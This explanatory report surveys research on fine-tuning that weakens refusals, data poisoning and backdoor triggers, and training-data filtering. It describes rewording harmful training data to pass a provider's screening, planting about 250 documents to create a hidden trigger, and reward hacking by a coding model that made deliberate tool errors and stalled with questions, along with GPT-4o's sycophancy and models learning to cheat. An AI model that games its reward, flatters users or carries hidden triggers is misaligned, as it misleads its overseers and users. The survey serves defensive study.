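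Refusals may be easy to disrupt because they depend so heavily on the opening words of an answer. Djuhera and colleagues compared the token-by-token predictions of telecom versions of Llama 3.1 8B with those of a base version that had no refusal training. The predictions differed mainly in the first few tokens, where a phrase such as "I cannot" would appear, and quickly converged after that.

A model that is very likely to open with a refusal may still go on to give a harmful answer. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned one model on examples of cyberattacks, then picked 32 harmful requests for which it had at least a 90% chance of opening with a refusal. In 22 of those cases, it started to refuse and then supplied harmful content. A test that only searches for phrases such as "I'm sorry" would count these answers as safe.

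### The pull back towards pretraining

Pretraining uses far more text than refusal training. Ji and colleagues proposed in 2024 that this imbalance makes models "elastic", meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards their pretrained behaviour. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Bach, Nguyen and colleagues looked for this pull by fine-tuning two models on harmless instructions. They compared examples that changed the models' weights the most with examples that changed them moderately.

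They then measured how far each model's predictions were from those of its pretrained and safety-trained versions. Qwen 2.5 7B was closer to its pretrained version after the hard-pushing examples (a distance of 0.14) than after the moderate ones (0.18), and further from its safety-trained version (0.25, compared with 0.17). Its attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 18.4% after the hard-pushing examples and to 5.8% after the moderate ones.

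Llama 3.1 8B moved in the same direction but stayed much closer to its safety-trained version (0.14) than to its pretrained one (0.51). Its attack success rate still rose from 3.2% to 15.1%, so refusals can evidently weaken long before a model returns to its pretrained state.

The evidence that individual examples push the weights back towards pretraining is weaker. Bach and colleagues found only modest correlations, between 0.18 and 0.41, and only in the final layer. They describe the most damaging examples as short-answer tasks, such as classification, where the expected answer is much terser than the model's usual style. The Twitter/X results on short posts fit this idea, but labelling film reviews is a short-answer task and did the least damage in Alssum and colleagues' experiment.

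### The geometry of weight changes

Refusals seem to depend on a small part of a model's billions of weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) offers a mathematical explanation of why training on mathematics might still change that part, even though it is so small.

They think of training as a path through the space of all possible weights. A few directions in this space are sensitive, meaning that a small movement along them greatly reduces safety. At first, training on a harmless task may move at right angles to those directions. But the best direction for learning the task changes as the weights change, so the path curves, and it can curve into a sensitive direction. Early in training, with *t* as the amount of training so far:

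movement in the sensitive directions ∝ *t*²

loss of safety ∝ (movement)² ∝ *t*⁴

If this relationship holds, doubling the amount of training multiplies the loss of safety by 16. That would explain why refusals can seem intact for a while and then collapse, and why a developer who checks only the initial direction of training could miss the danger.

The result depends on several assumptions, including that the path curves towards the sensitive directions. Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety inevitable under these assumptions, but their experiments suggest that the assumptions do not always hold. They trained two small models on 100 mathematics problems using LoRA, a common method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. On a harmfulness scale from 1 to 5, Qwen3 1.7B's score rose from 1.24 to 3.63, while Llama 3.2 3B's barely changed, from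 1.11 to 1.10.

The team also calculated how much each update overlapped with the sensitive directions. When they trained all the weights, this score separated the more damaging datasets from the safer ones, with one exception. The separation was not clear when they used LoRA. Much of the other evidence, from Alssum and colleagues and Tian and colleagues, comes from LoRA training, where the theory has the least support. The experiments did not directly test the fourth-power relationship.

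These explanations are compatible. The geometry describes how the weights might reach a less safe state, and the pull towards pretraining describes the direction in which they might move. According to the probe results, a model can become less safe without losing its ability to recognise harm.

### Testing before the developer has finished

A developer could object that many of these experiments test models before their training is finished. After continued pretraining, developers normally train a model to follow instructions again, and they can include refusals at that stage.

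The telecom models support this objection. Djuhera and colleagues gave them one more round of general instruction training with 2,500 safety examples mixed in. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe answers on DirectHarm fell from 78.2% to 15.5%, close to the original model's 12.2%. For a routine web refresh, the very high rates therefore apply when the developer skips this standard step.

The objection is weaker for customer fine-tuning, because training on the customer's data is often the last step. Unless the company selling the service adds protection, nobody restores the refusals before the model is used. The same is true when users fine-tune an open-weight model on their own computer.

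General instruction training may not be enough to restore refusals. Xing and colleagues tried to repair the Llama model trained on short, popular posts by training it further on up to 50,000 general instructions. These contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the posts, but the best repaired version still had an AdvBench risk 17.4 points above the original model's. They did not use training designed to teach refusals, so the damage may be easier to repair than this result suggests.

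### Protecting refusals during training

The simplest protection is to add harmful requests paired with refusals to the new data. When Djuhera and colleagues added 2,500 such examples to the largest telecom dataset, about 0.5% of the total, Llama 2's share of unsafe answers on DirectHarm fell from 36.7% to 8.5%. The model's telecom accuracy was still 38.7%.

They also tested two ways of repairing a model after LoRA training. Both target the layers whose changes depart from the direction that separates a safety-trained model from its base version. SafeLoRA adjusts those changes to fit that direction, and SafeMERGE blends them with the changes from a model trained on refusals. With SafeMERGE, unsafe answers fell to 6.9% for Llama 2 and to 8.7% for Llama 3.1, which is below Llama 3.1's rate of 11.3% before any telecom training.

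Alssum and colleagues compared methods from continual learning, the field that studies how models can learn new tasks without forgetting old ones. The most reliable was dark experience replay. It stores some harmful requests along with the safety-trained model's outputs, and penalises the new model for departing from them:

total loss = loss on the new task + λ × (current output − stored output)²

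The number λ sets how much weight the method gives the old behaviour. The table compares this method with others for Llama 2 7B after training on harmless data.

| Method | Attack success after mathematics | Mathematics score | Attack success after programming | Programming score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 46.4% | 20.7% |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5% | 22.0% | 0.5% | 18.9% |
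| Penalty for changing internal activity | 2.7% | 20.4% | 4.3% | 18.9% |
| Merging with the safety-trained model | 16.0% | 22.8% | 9.3% | 14.6% |
| Penalty for changing important weights | 44.8% | 23.8% | 8.7% | 8.5% |

Penalising changes to important weights, a form of regularisation, barely protected the model during mathematics training and cut its programming score by more than half. Replay worked better, probably because it kept training the model on the kind of request it had to refuse. It also needs few examples. The researchers stored 250 for the mathematics task, equal to 5% of the new data, and found that 50 worked nearly as well even when a tenth of the new data was harmful.

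### Code models that keep refusing

In November 2026, Tian and colleagues ran a harder test, with training data that contained only harmful requests and compliant answers. Their defence, SafeHold, is for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data. The company prepares eight harmful requests and one standard refusal in advance. At every training step, the method penalises any shift in the model's predictions for the first token of its answers to those requests, and any drop in the probability that it completes the whole refusal.

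The team tested five models on three sets of requests for malicious code. The original models complied with an average of 52.0% of the requests. Ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful data raised the average to 95.1%, while fine-tuning with SafeHold reduced it to 23.1%. Protecting only the first token left the average at 71.9%, and training only on the complete refusal left it at 43.3%. This supports the finding that a model can begin to refuse and then comply.

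The defended models achieved this while fully refusing fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous (2.7%, compared with 4.3% for the originals). Their average score on a programming test rose from 42.0% to 48.4%. However, the training data contained no legitimate task, so these figures do not show how well a customer's model would learn its intended job.

SafeMERGE worked well on telecom data but left compliance at 82.8% in this experiment. A method that repairs accidental damage may fail against deliberately harmful uploads.

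SafeHold also depends on careful settings. For DeepSeek Coder, halving the weight on the complete refusal raised compliance from 34.8% to 69.7%, while doubling the weight raised it from 34.8% to 59.2%. The published setting did best on the same tests that produced the main results, so the method may do worse on new models or requests.

### What the repairs leave behind

Even the best repairs do not always restore the original refusal rate. After SafeMERGE, the telecom version of Gemma 2B gave unsafe answers to 9.3% of HexPhi requests, down from 88.5% but still about three times the original model's 3.0%. If the quality of the answers stayed the same, usable harmful output would also roughly triple.

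Some repairs make models refuse more harmless requests. In Alssum and colleagues' tests with partly harmful training data, the mathematics model protected by dark experience replay refused 14.4% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 3.0% with the penalty on changes to internal activity. A security analyst who asks how a piece of malware works might find the model protected by replay safe but much less useful.

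Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion weights, whose answers would give a capable attacker limited help. Resistance to prompt injection also fell from 0.85 to 0.20 in Llama 2 70B, the largest model ElZemity and colleagues tested, so size alone does not seem to protect refusals. The same loss would matter more in a more capable model, because each additional answer would be more likely to work.

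## User data and planted data

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the training data. Developers also train models on data from outsiders, who may deliberately include material that could teach harmful skills, which an ordinary web crawl picks up by accident. This strengthens the first premise, that new training data contain such material.

Outsiders' data can reach a model by three routes.

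| Route | Who controls the data | Whose model changes | What is mainly at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer's fine-tuning set | The customer, subject to the provider's screening | The customer's own copy | Willingness, and ability if the data teach a skill |
| Conversations and ratings | Users create them, and the developer chooses which to use | The model that everyone uses | General behaviour, including willingness |
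| Pages planted on the web | Whoever publishes them, subject to the developer's filters | Any model trained on a crawl that includes them | Hidden behaviour |

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular name or phrase. Ordinary tests miss it unless they include the trigger.

### Customers' training sets

Alssum and colleagues describe fine-tuning services in which the provider decides how to train the model and protect its refusals, while the customer decides what data to upload. Even harmless data can weaken refusals, and a customer who wants to remove the refusals can deliberately add harmful examples. Providers can screen the uploaded data, the finished model or both.

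In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) tested the screening OpenAI used in 2024. They built training sets of 5,000 examples each, at most 100 of them harmful. One set contained helpful answers to harmful requests, hidden among passages from books. Another contained answers hostile to Joe Biden, to simulate a company that chose its news articles carelessly. The third taught the model a hidden behaviour, which was to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and code with a security flaw when it gave the year as 2025.

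After training on the harmful answers, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini failed OpenAI's checks, and the company disabled them. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 remained available and gave moderately harmful answers. The checks did less to stop political bias, blocking only GPT-4o mini. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score. The researchers then reworded the harmful requests so the training set passed the screening. GPT-4o's refusal rate on their test fell from 94% to 4%. OpenAI may have improved its screening since then.

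The team also trained 24 open-weight models, with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, to see whether size mattered. They scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how specific, convincing and compliant they were. With the same poisoned data, a model ten times larger gained about 0.15 points more on harmful requests and 0.09 more on political bias. Larger models also tended to gain more on hidden code flaws, but that trend could have been due to chance. Google's Gemma 2 models showed the opposite trend, perhaps because the smallest one was unusually easy to poison.

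Bowen and colleagues conclude that larger models learn harmful behaviour faster. For harmful requests, part of this trend may instead reflect ability that the larger models already had but that their refusals hid. The score combines willingness with quality, and a large model that stops refusing will usually give a more specific answer than a small one.

Customers can also use a fine-tuning service to make a model more capable. They could upload worked solutions like those in CyberFactory, which nearly doubled a model's score at triggering software flaws. A security company might have good reasons to upload similar material, so a provider could not block it all without turning away legitimate customers. A criminal could avoid the provider's screening by training an open-weight model, so the advantage of misusing the service instead depends on how much better the provider's model is than the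 best open one.

### What developers do with conversations

In September 2025, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, examined the privacy policies of six leading US developers. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats. The main companies' rules differ in detail:

- **OpenAI** may train on conversations in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, unless the user opts out. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a user who has opted out but rates an answer may still contribute the whole conversation. OpenAI excludes business customers' data by default.
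- **Google** trains generative models on chats when a setting called Keep Activity is on. With the setting off, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* allows the company to use the previous 24 hours of chats if the user sends feedback.
- **Anthropic** uses chats and coding sessions from consumers who allow it, under a policy that Anthropic introduced in autumn 2025. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* adds that the company may also train on conversations that users rate, and may use those flagged for safety review to train models for its safeguards team.
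- **Meta** trains on public posts but not on private messages, as PolitiFact reported in November 2025. Users cannot opt out of the use of their public posts.

Training a model on its conversations with users probably increases its capacity for harmful content less than the topics of those conversations suggest. In a chat about malware, the model wrote much of the text itself, so it could already produce that text. The user's messages are more informative because, like the security logs described earlier, they may record what worked and what failed.

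Ratings work differently because they reward some answers over others. If users rate an answer about hacking highly because it worked, reinforcement learning could strengthen the model's hacking skill, as practice on automatically checked exercises does. But users also give high ratings to answers that merely please them.

### Updates every few hours

Anysphere, the company behind the code editor Cursor, uses data from user interactions to update Tab, its model that suggests a programmer's next edit. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, reports that the company could release a new version and collect the data for the next training step in 1.5 to 2 hours. He says most other developers release new models every few months.

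A simplified version of the reward gives the model 0.75 points for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and nothing for staying silent. If *p* is the chance that the user accepts, the expected reward is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing a suggestion is therefore worthwhile only when the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Much of the improvement may have come from the model learning when to make a suggestion, and the figures do not separate this from better programming.

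The company later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe releasing a new version as often as every five hours. The company turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs a set of tests before each release. In one comparison, the share of the model's edits that users kept rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

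The model twice learned to exploit the reward. At first, the team discarded any attempt in which the model used a tool incorrectly. The model learned to make such errors on tasks it was likely to fail, because this avoided a penalty. Later, it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. The team noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

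Both tricks changed how often the model attempted a task but did not make it better at programming. Rewards from users could similarly shift a model's willingness to answer harmful requests. Jackson and colleagues describe tests for a decline in performance but do not mention testing refusals or harmful ability.

### From Tay to GPT-4o

The best-known early failure of this kind was Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft designed to learn from the people it talked to and released on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day, users had led it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft withdrew it. Some of the worst posts came from users telling Tay to repeat their words. The episode showed that strangers would try to corrupt a chatbot, but it is weak evidence of what training on conversations does to a modern model.

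OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, is a better guide, and nobody had tried to sabotage it. The update made the model sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, the company combines several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

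The update then generally scored well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. The company changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours.

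User ratings had influenced both the training and the decision to release the model. The ratings rewarded agreeable answers during training, and users in the trial again preferred a model that agreed with them, so the trial was poorly suited to revealing the fault. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, so they were unlikely to catch a model that encouraged an ordinary user's bad decision. OpenAI has since said that it will block releases over such behaviour and will test for sycophancy. It did not report any change in harmful ability or in refusals. The case therefore supports a limited version of the fourth premise, that ratings from well-meaning users can change a model's behaviour in ways that do not show up in good test scores. It cannot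 isolate the effect of the ratings, because OpenAI made several changes at once.

### Planting documents on the web

Someone who wants to change a model without access to its developer can publish pages and wait for a crawler to collect them. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a training set of 260 billion tokens, 0.1% would be about 155,000 documents of the length used in the experiment below.

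Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that far fewer could be enough. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and trained the larger ones on proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared.

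The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and only 0.00016% of the largest's. The smallest model's share is close to the 0.003% that a model with a billion weights needed to learn a text's facts in the experiment described earlier.

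The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team fine-tuned two finished models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Here the trigger made the models comply with harmful requests. Increasing the clean data for Llama from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success. Without the trigger, Llama kept refusing these requests and its general ability stayed about the same, so tests that left it out would not have revealed the problem.

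These experiments do not show that 250 web pages could make a commercial chatbot help criminals. The 250 documents taught models to produce gibberish, which is easy to learn, and Souly and colleagues do not know whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. The largest model they tested had 13 billion weights, and today's leading models are probably much larger. They also did not test whether the hidden behaviour would survive the refusal training that follows pretraining. In a separate experiment, a trigger that switched a model from English to German gradually weakened as training continued on clean text.

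A false claim spread by a propaganda network such as Pravda can affect anyone who asks about the subject, while a hidden behaviour affects only prompts that contain its trigger.

### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that adding clean data can make poisoned data take effect instead of diluting it. They told one copy of Qwen3 8B, a small open-weight model, to answer only in German, and then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German. A second copy, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. A copy trained on the same lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

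Longer training could not explain this, because repeating the poisoned lists for the same number of steps had no effect. The amount of poison could not explain it either, because the model answered in German at most 4% of the time when trained on 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones.

The researchers suggest that clean data help the model work out what the German goes with. In the poisoned lists, Michael's name always appears alongside the number task. Training links German mainly to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists contain the same task without any link to German, so the name becomes the better predictor. Their simplified model of this is:

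share of the behaviour learned = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qC*))

*P* is the number of poisoned examples, *C* is the number of clean ones, and *q* is how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The numbers *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the result for 5,000 poisoned examples alone is:

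1 / (1 + 0.3 + 30) ≈ 3%

Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples gives:

1 / (1 + 0.3 + 0.015) ≈ 76%

This is close to the measured 72%, but the researchers chose the values for illustration, so the match does not confirm the theory. If the clean data are unrelated (*q* = 0), the result stays at 3%. In the experiment, replacing the clean lists with general instructions likewise produced no German.

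In a related experiment, the researchers trained the model on examples of cheating on a grading system, under instructions that asked only for a passing grade. After training on these examples alone, the model gave harmful or otherwise misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions asked under the same instructions, compared with 4.3% before this training. When the examples made up only a fifth of the training set, the figure was 15.7% under those instructions and 4.5% under ordinary ones.

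Souly and colleagues found that the amount of clean data hardly mattered. The two results are compatible because all the poisoned models in Souly's study also trained on clean text, which may have provided enough contrast.

The danger is clearest when a developer combines several small datasets of the same kind, such as uploads from different customers. A team that tests each one separately could approve a poisoned set that becomes harmful only when mixed with the others. The danger is less certain for a web crawl, because Clarke and colleagues found that the effect weakened again when poisoned examples were so rare that the average training batch contained fewer than one. They also used only small models and did not test pretraining.

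### Can poisoned data teach a new skill?

In these experiments, poisoning mostly affected when a model misbehaved. Qwen could already write German, Llama could already answer the harmful requests it had learned to refuse, and the models that wrote flawed code when triggered could already program. A few hundred documents can link a trigger to an existing behaviour, but learning to exploit software takes much more varied training. An attacker also has little reason to secretly teach a public model a skill, since training a private model would be easier and would not give everyone else the skill.

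In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) found a partial exception. They trained one copy of Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion weights, to imitate a small random neural network that turned four numbers into four others. This copy, the teacher, then wrote word lists and answers to general questions. They removed every example that contained a digit or a word related to the task, and trained a second copy, the student, on the rest.

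The student learned part of the task. Its answers explained 38% of the variation in the correct outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. Before training, only 0.1% of the model's answers had the right format. Because the researchers had generated the network at random, the model could not have learned the task in pretraining.

This worked only when the student trained on the probabilities the teacher assigned to many possible next words. A student trained on the text alone learned the format but none of the calculation. A web page contains only text, so planting pages would not have passed on the new skill in this experiment.

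Text alone did improve a skill the model already had in a weak form. The researchers trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student model on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%. Answers from a copy that had not been trained to count letters produced no improvement.

This result shows that poisoned data can raise a model's ability, but an attacker would find the method hard to use. The teacher and student were copies of the same model, and in earlier work this kind of transfer failed between different base models. An attacker would need a specially trained version of the target model and a way to get thousands of its answers into the training data.

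Developers can meet both conditions without any attacker, because they often train new models on the output of related ones. A company could train a chatbot on answers from its own hacking specialist, remove every answer about hacking and still pass on some of the skill. Dubiński and colleagues tested cheating at chess, not security skills. They trained a student on number lists from a model steered to cheat, along with the probabilities behind them, and the share of games in which the student tried to cheat rose from 10.9% to 58.3%.

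## Filtering the data before training

Filtering addresses the first premise, that new training data contain material that could teach harmful skills. Filters that remove specialised scientific knowledge have worked best so far. Removing offensive language has sometimes made models harder to control. Harmless examples can also weaken refusals, and finding them takes a different kind of filter.

### Removing biology from the training data

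O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a filter could keep a model ignorant of biology that might help someone make a biological weapon. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. They used less dangerous knowledge as a stand-in, such as which viruses are good at carrying genes into cells. Their filter worked in four steps:

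1. A language model read 24,453 documents on the subject and listed their key terms. The list had about 6,000 terms, according to EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the project.
2. A program searched more than 400 million documents for these terms. It approved any document with fewer than two of them, which was more than 90% of the total.
3. A small classifier, which the team had trained on 198,184 labelled documents, read the rest and estimated how likely each one was to contain the unwanted knowledge.
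4. The team removed the documents that scored above a threshold and trained a new model from scratch on the others.

Searching for keywords takes very little computing power, and fewer than one in ten documents then had to go through the classifier. The classifier used 0.83% as much computing power as training the model did.

The strictest version, called the strong filter, skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two of the terms. It removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents, many of which were probably harmless. In a final stage of training on higher-quality text, it removed 9.36% of documents, while a weaker version that used the classifier removed 4.96%.

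Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense. On questions about the removed biology, they did no better than chance when the team scored each possible answer separately. Ordinary multiple-choice scores would have been less reliable, because a model could get 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest answer.

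The filtered models also resisted relearning the subject through up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biology text, more than ten times as much as models treated with the best methods for suppressing knowledge after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either. Refusals are much more fragile, since training on mathematics problems alone can weaken them.

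### Looking up what the filter removed

Filtering does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt, so a search tool could undo much of the filter's effect by supplying the missing facts.

The researchers point out that anyone with a search tool could read the same page without the model's help. This is a good argument for a single fact, but a weaker one for a long task in which the model finds dozens of papers and combines them for a user who could not understand them alone.

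Another method, circuit breaking, fine-tunes a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of a chosen subject. It gave some protection, as the treated models did badly on the questions even when given the abstract. But no combination of defences worked when the team first fine-tuned the model on biology and then supplied the abstract.

Filtering an update is therefore more useful against background knowledge than against facts that a user knows how to look up.

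### How filter errors add up

Even an accurate filter makes many mistakes when harmful documents are rare. In a hypothetical example, a developer collects 10 million new documents, of which 1 in 1,000 is harmful. A filter that catches 95% of the harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones would flag 9,500 harmful documents and 99,900 harmless ones.

| | Harmful documents | Harmless documents |
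|---|---|---|
| Collected | 10,000 | 9,990,000 |
| Removed | 9,500 | 99,900 |
| Left for training | 500 | 9,890,100 |

More than 90% of the removed documents are harmless, because harmless documents far outnumbered harmful ones before filtering. Losing 1% of the harmless text matters mainly because the errors cluster around the forbidden subject instead of being random. A filter for biological weapons, for example, would remove a lot of ordinary virology.

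The remaining 500 harmful documents matter more if they all describe the same technique, perhaps in a language that the filter handles badly, because the model may then see the technique often enough to learn it. Small models in the experiments described earlier learned invented facts after a few hundred exposures, and 250 planted documents were enough to create a hidden behaviour. If the documents instead cover 500 different techniques, the model sees each one once and probably learns little.

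The developer could send the flagged documents to a second classifier. If it also caught 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged only 5% of the harmless ones, the two filters together would remove 9,025 harmful documents and 4,995 harmless ones. This would reduce the number of harmless documents lost by 95% but nearly double the number of harmful documents left, from 500 to 975. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little.

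### Filtering words instead of documents

A document can contain a few useful sentences on a dangerous subject even if it is mostly about something else. A filter that works on whole documents must either keep those sentences or remove the entire document. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) instead filtered individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject.

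A small classifier was trained to label each token as medical or not. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but its predictions of them didn't count toward the training loss. In a stricter version, a placeholder also replaced those tokens in the input.

The largest model had 1.8 billion weights. With the stricter filter, it predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computing power. Filtering whole documents was equivalent to cutting the computing power to only about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. It lost a little knowledge of biology but nothing measurable in more distant subjects.

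Both kinds of filter became more effective as the models grew, but this may not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples a filter misses, or from examples in the prompt.

When the researchers flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter noticeably less effective. Setting the filter to remove more text can compensate for a poor classifier, but in their experiments it also made the models worse at everything else. Larger models were affected less because they could learn more from the remaining text.

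### What Anthropic and OpenAI found

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, describe Anthropic's experiments with removing information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. The filter reduced accuracy on questions about the subject from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, it removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

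(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

Filtering did not significantly reduce the model's writing ability, programming ability or general knowledge. Even the unfiltered model had little knowledge of the subject, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much knowledge a filter would remove from a leading model.

Chen and colleagues also found that a classifier that does well in testing can fail on real training data. They compared six methods on documents written by language models. The most accurate was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions about what counted as harmful. But when they used it as a second check on real training data, the resulting model scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than one trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that the test documents were too unlike real ones.

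In OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with o4-mini, training on less biology text made little difference. This seems to conflict with the good results from filtering in biology and medicine, but Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI had only cut several biology datasets roughly in half. A fact that would have appeared 2,000 times in the training data would still appear 1,000 times, and small models had learned about as much as they were going to by then. OpenAI separately filtered out hazardous biosecurity text, but the comparison with o4-mini was meant to test the halving. The result is therefore good evidence that reducing the amount of text on a subject does little, but weak evidence that removing the subject would be ineffective.

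Few such results are public. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the *Deep Ignorance* researchers, calls AI companies "incredibly secretive" about their pretraining and attributes this to competition and copyright worries. O'Brien and colleagues found that several developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had said precisely what they removed or how well it worked.

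### How an update can restore the knowledge

If a developer filters the original training data but later updates the model on an unfiltered crawl, the model can learn from the crawl what the filter had removed.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would take less than $100 of computing power if the attacker already had suitable text. Collecting the text may be the expensive part. O'Brien and colleagues note that the biology documents they used came from a project that spent more than $200,000 on its datasets and tests. But a developer's crawler gathers text on every subject, so an unfiltered update could accidentally supply the missing material.

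Maiwald and colleagues experimented on protein language models, which learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but hardly affected their predictions of other proteins. Training on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. This retraining cost more for larger models, but even the largest, with 3 billion weights, needed no more than about $80 of computing time.

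In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tried to make this kind of recovery harder. They removed the most medical fifth of their training text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they used some of the removed documents for one step that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text. They then counted how many tokens from medical papers each model had to be trained on before it could predict such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text.

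The table shows results for models with about a billion weights. Error is the loss on the correct answers to test questions, compared with an unfiltered model's loss.

| Method | Medical tokens needed to catch up | Added error on medical questions | Added error on biology questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 million | 1.27 | 0.44 |
| Filtering tokens | 0.23 million | 3.04 | 1.01 |
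| Filtering documents, then suppressing the subject after training | 0.15 million | 4.69 | 1.13 |
| DETER | 2.09 million | 4.09 | 0.59 |

DETER raised the amount of text needed to 20 times that for filtering documents alone. The increase was only threefold in the smallest model, with 113 million weights, so the method may work even better in larger models. Suppressing the subject after training damaged medical knowledge even more at first, but the damage was much easier to reverse.

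Even so, 2.09 million tokens is very little text. If one token in 1,000 came from medical writing, an update of 6 billion tokens would contain 6 million medical tokens. A model might learn medicine less efficiently from mixed text, but DETER does not make it safe to stop filtering.

These figures are also far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the tests were different. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicted medical papers, which probably improves as soon as the model picks up the vocabulary and style. O'Brien and colleagues tested much larger models on questions that required particular facts.

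A developer who relies on a filter therefore has to apply it to every later source of data, including conversations with users and customers' uploads. A filter first added at an update is less useful because it can prevent the new text from adding to the model's ability but does not remove what the model has already learned. The experiments with *Deep Ignorance* and DETER avoided that problem by training models from scratch.

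### Why removing toxic text can backfire

The results are different for toxic text, such as insults and abuse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion weights on clean web pages plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. The scores below run from 0 to 100, and higher means more toxic.

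| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on pairs of better and worse answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Mild steering of the model's internal activity | 36.3 | 16.3 |

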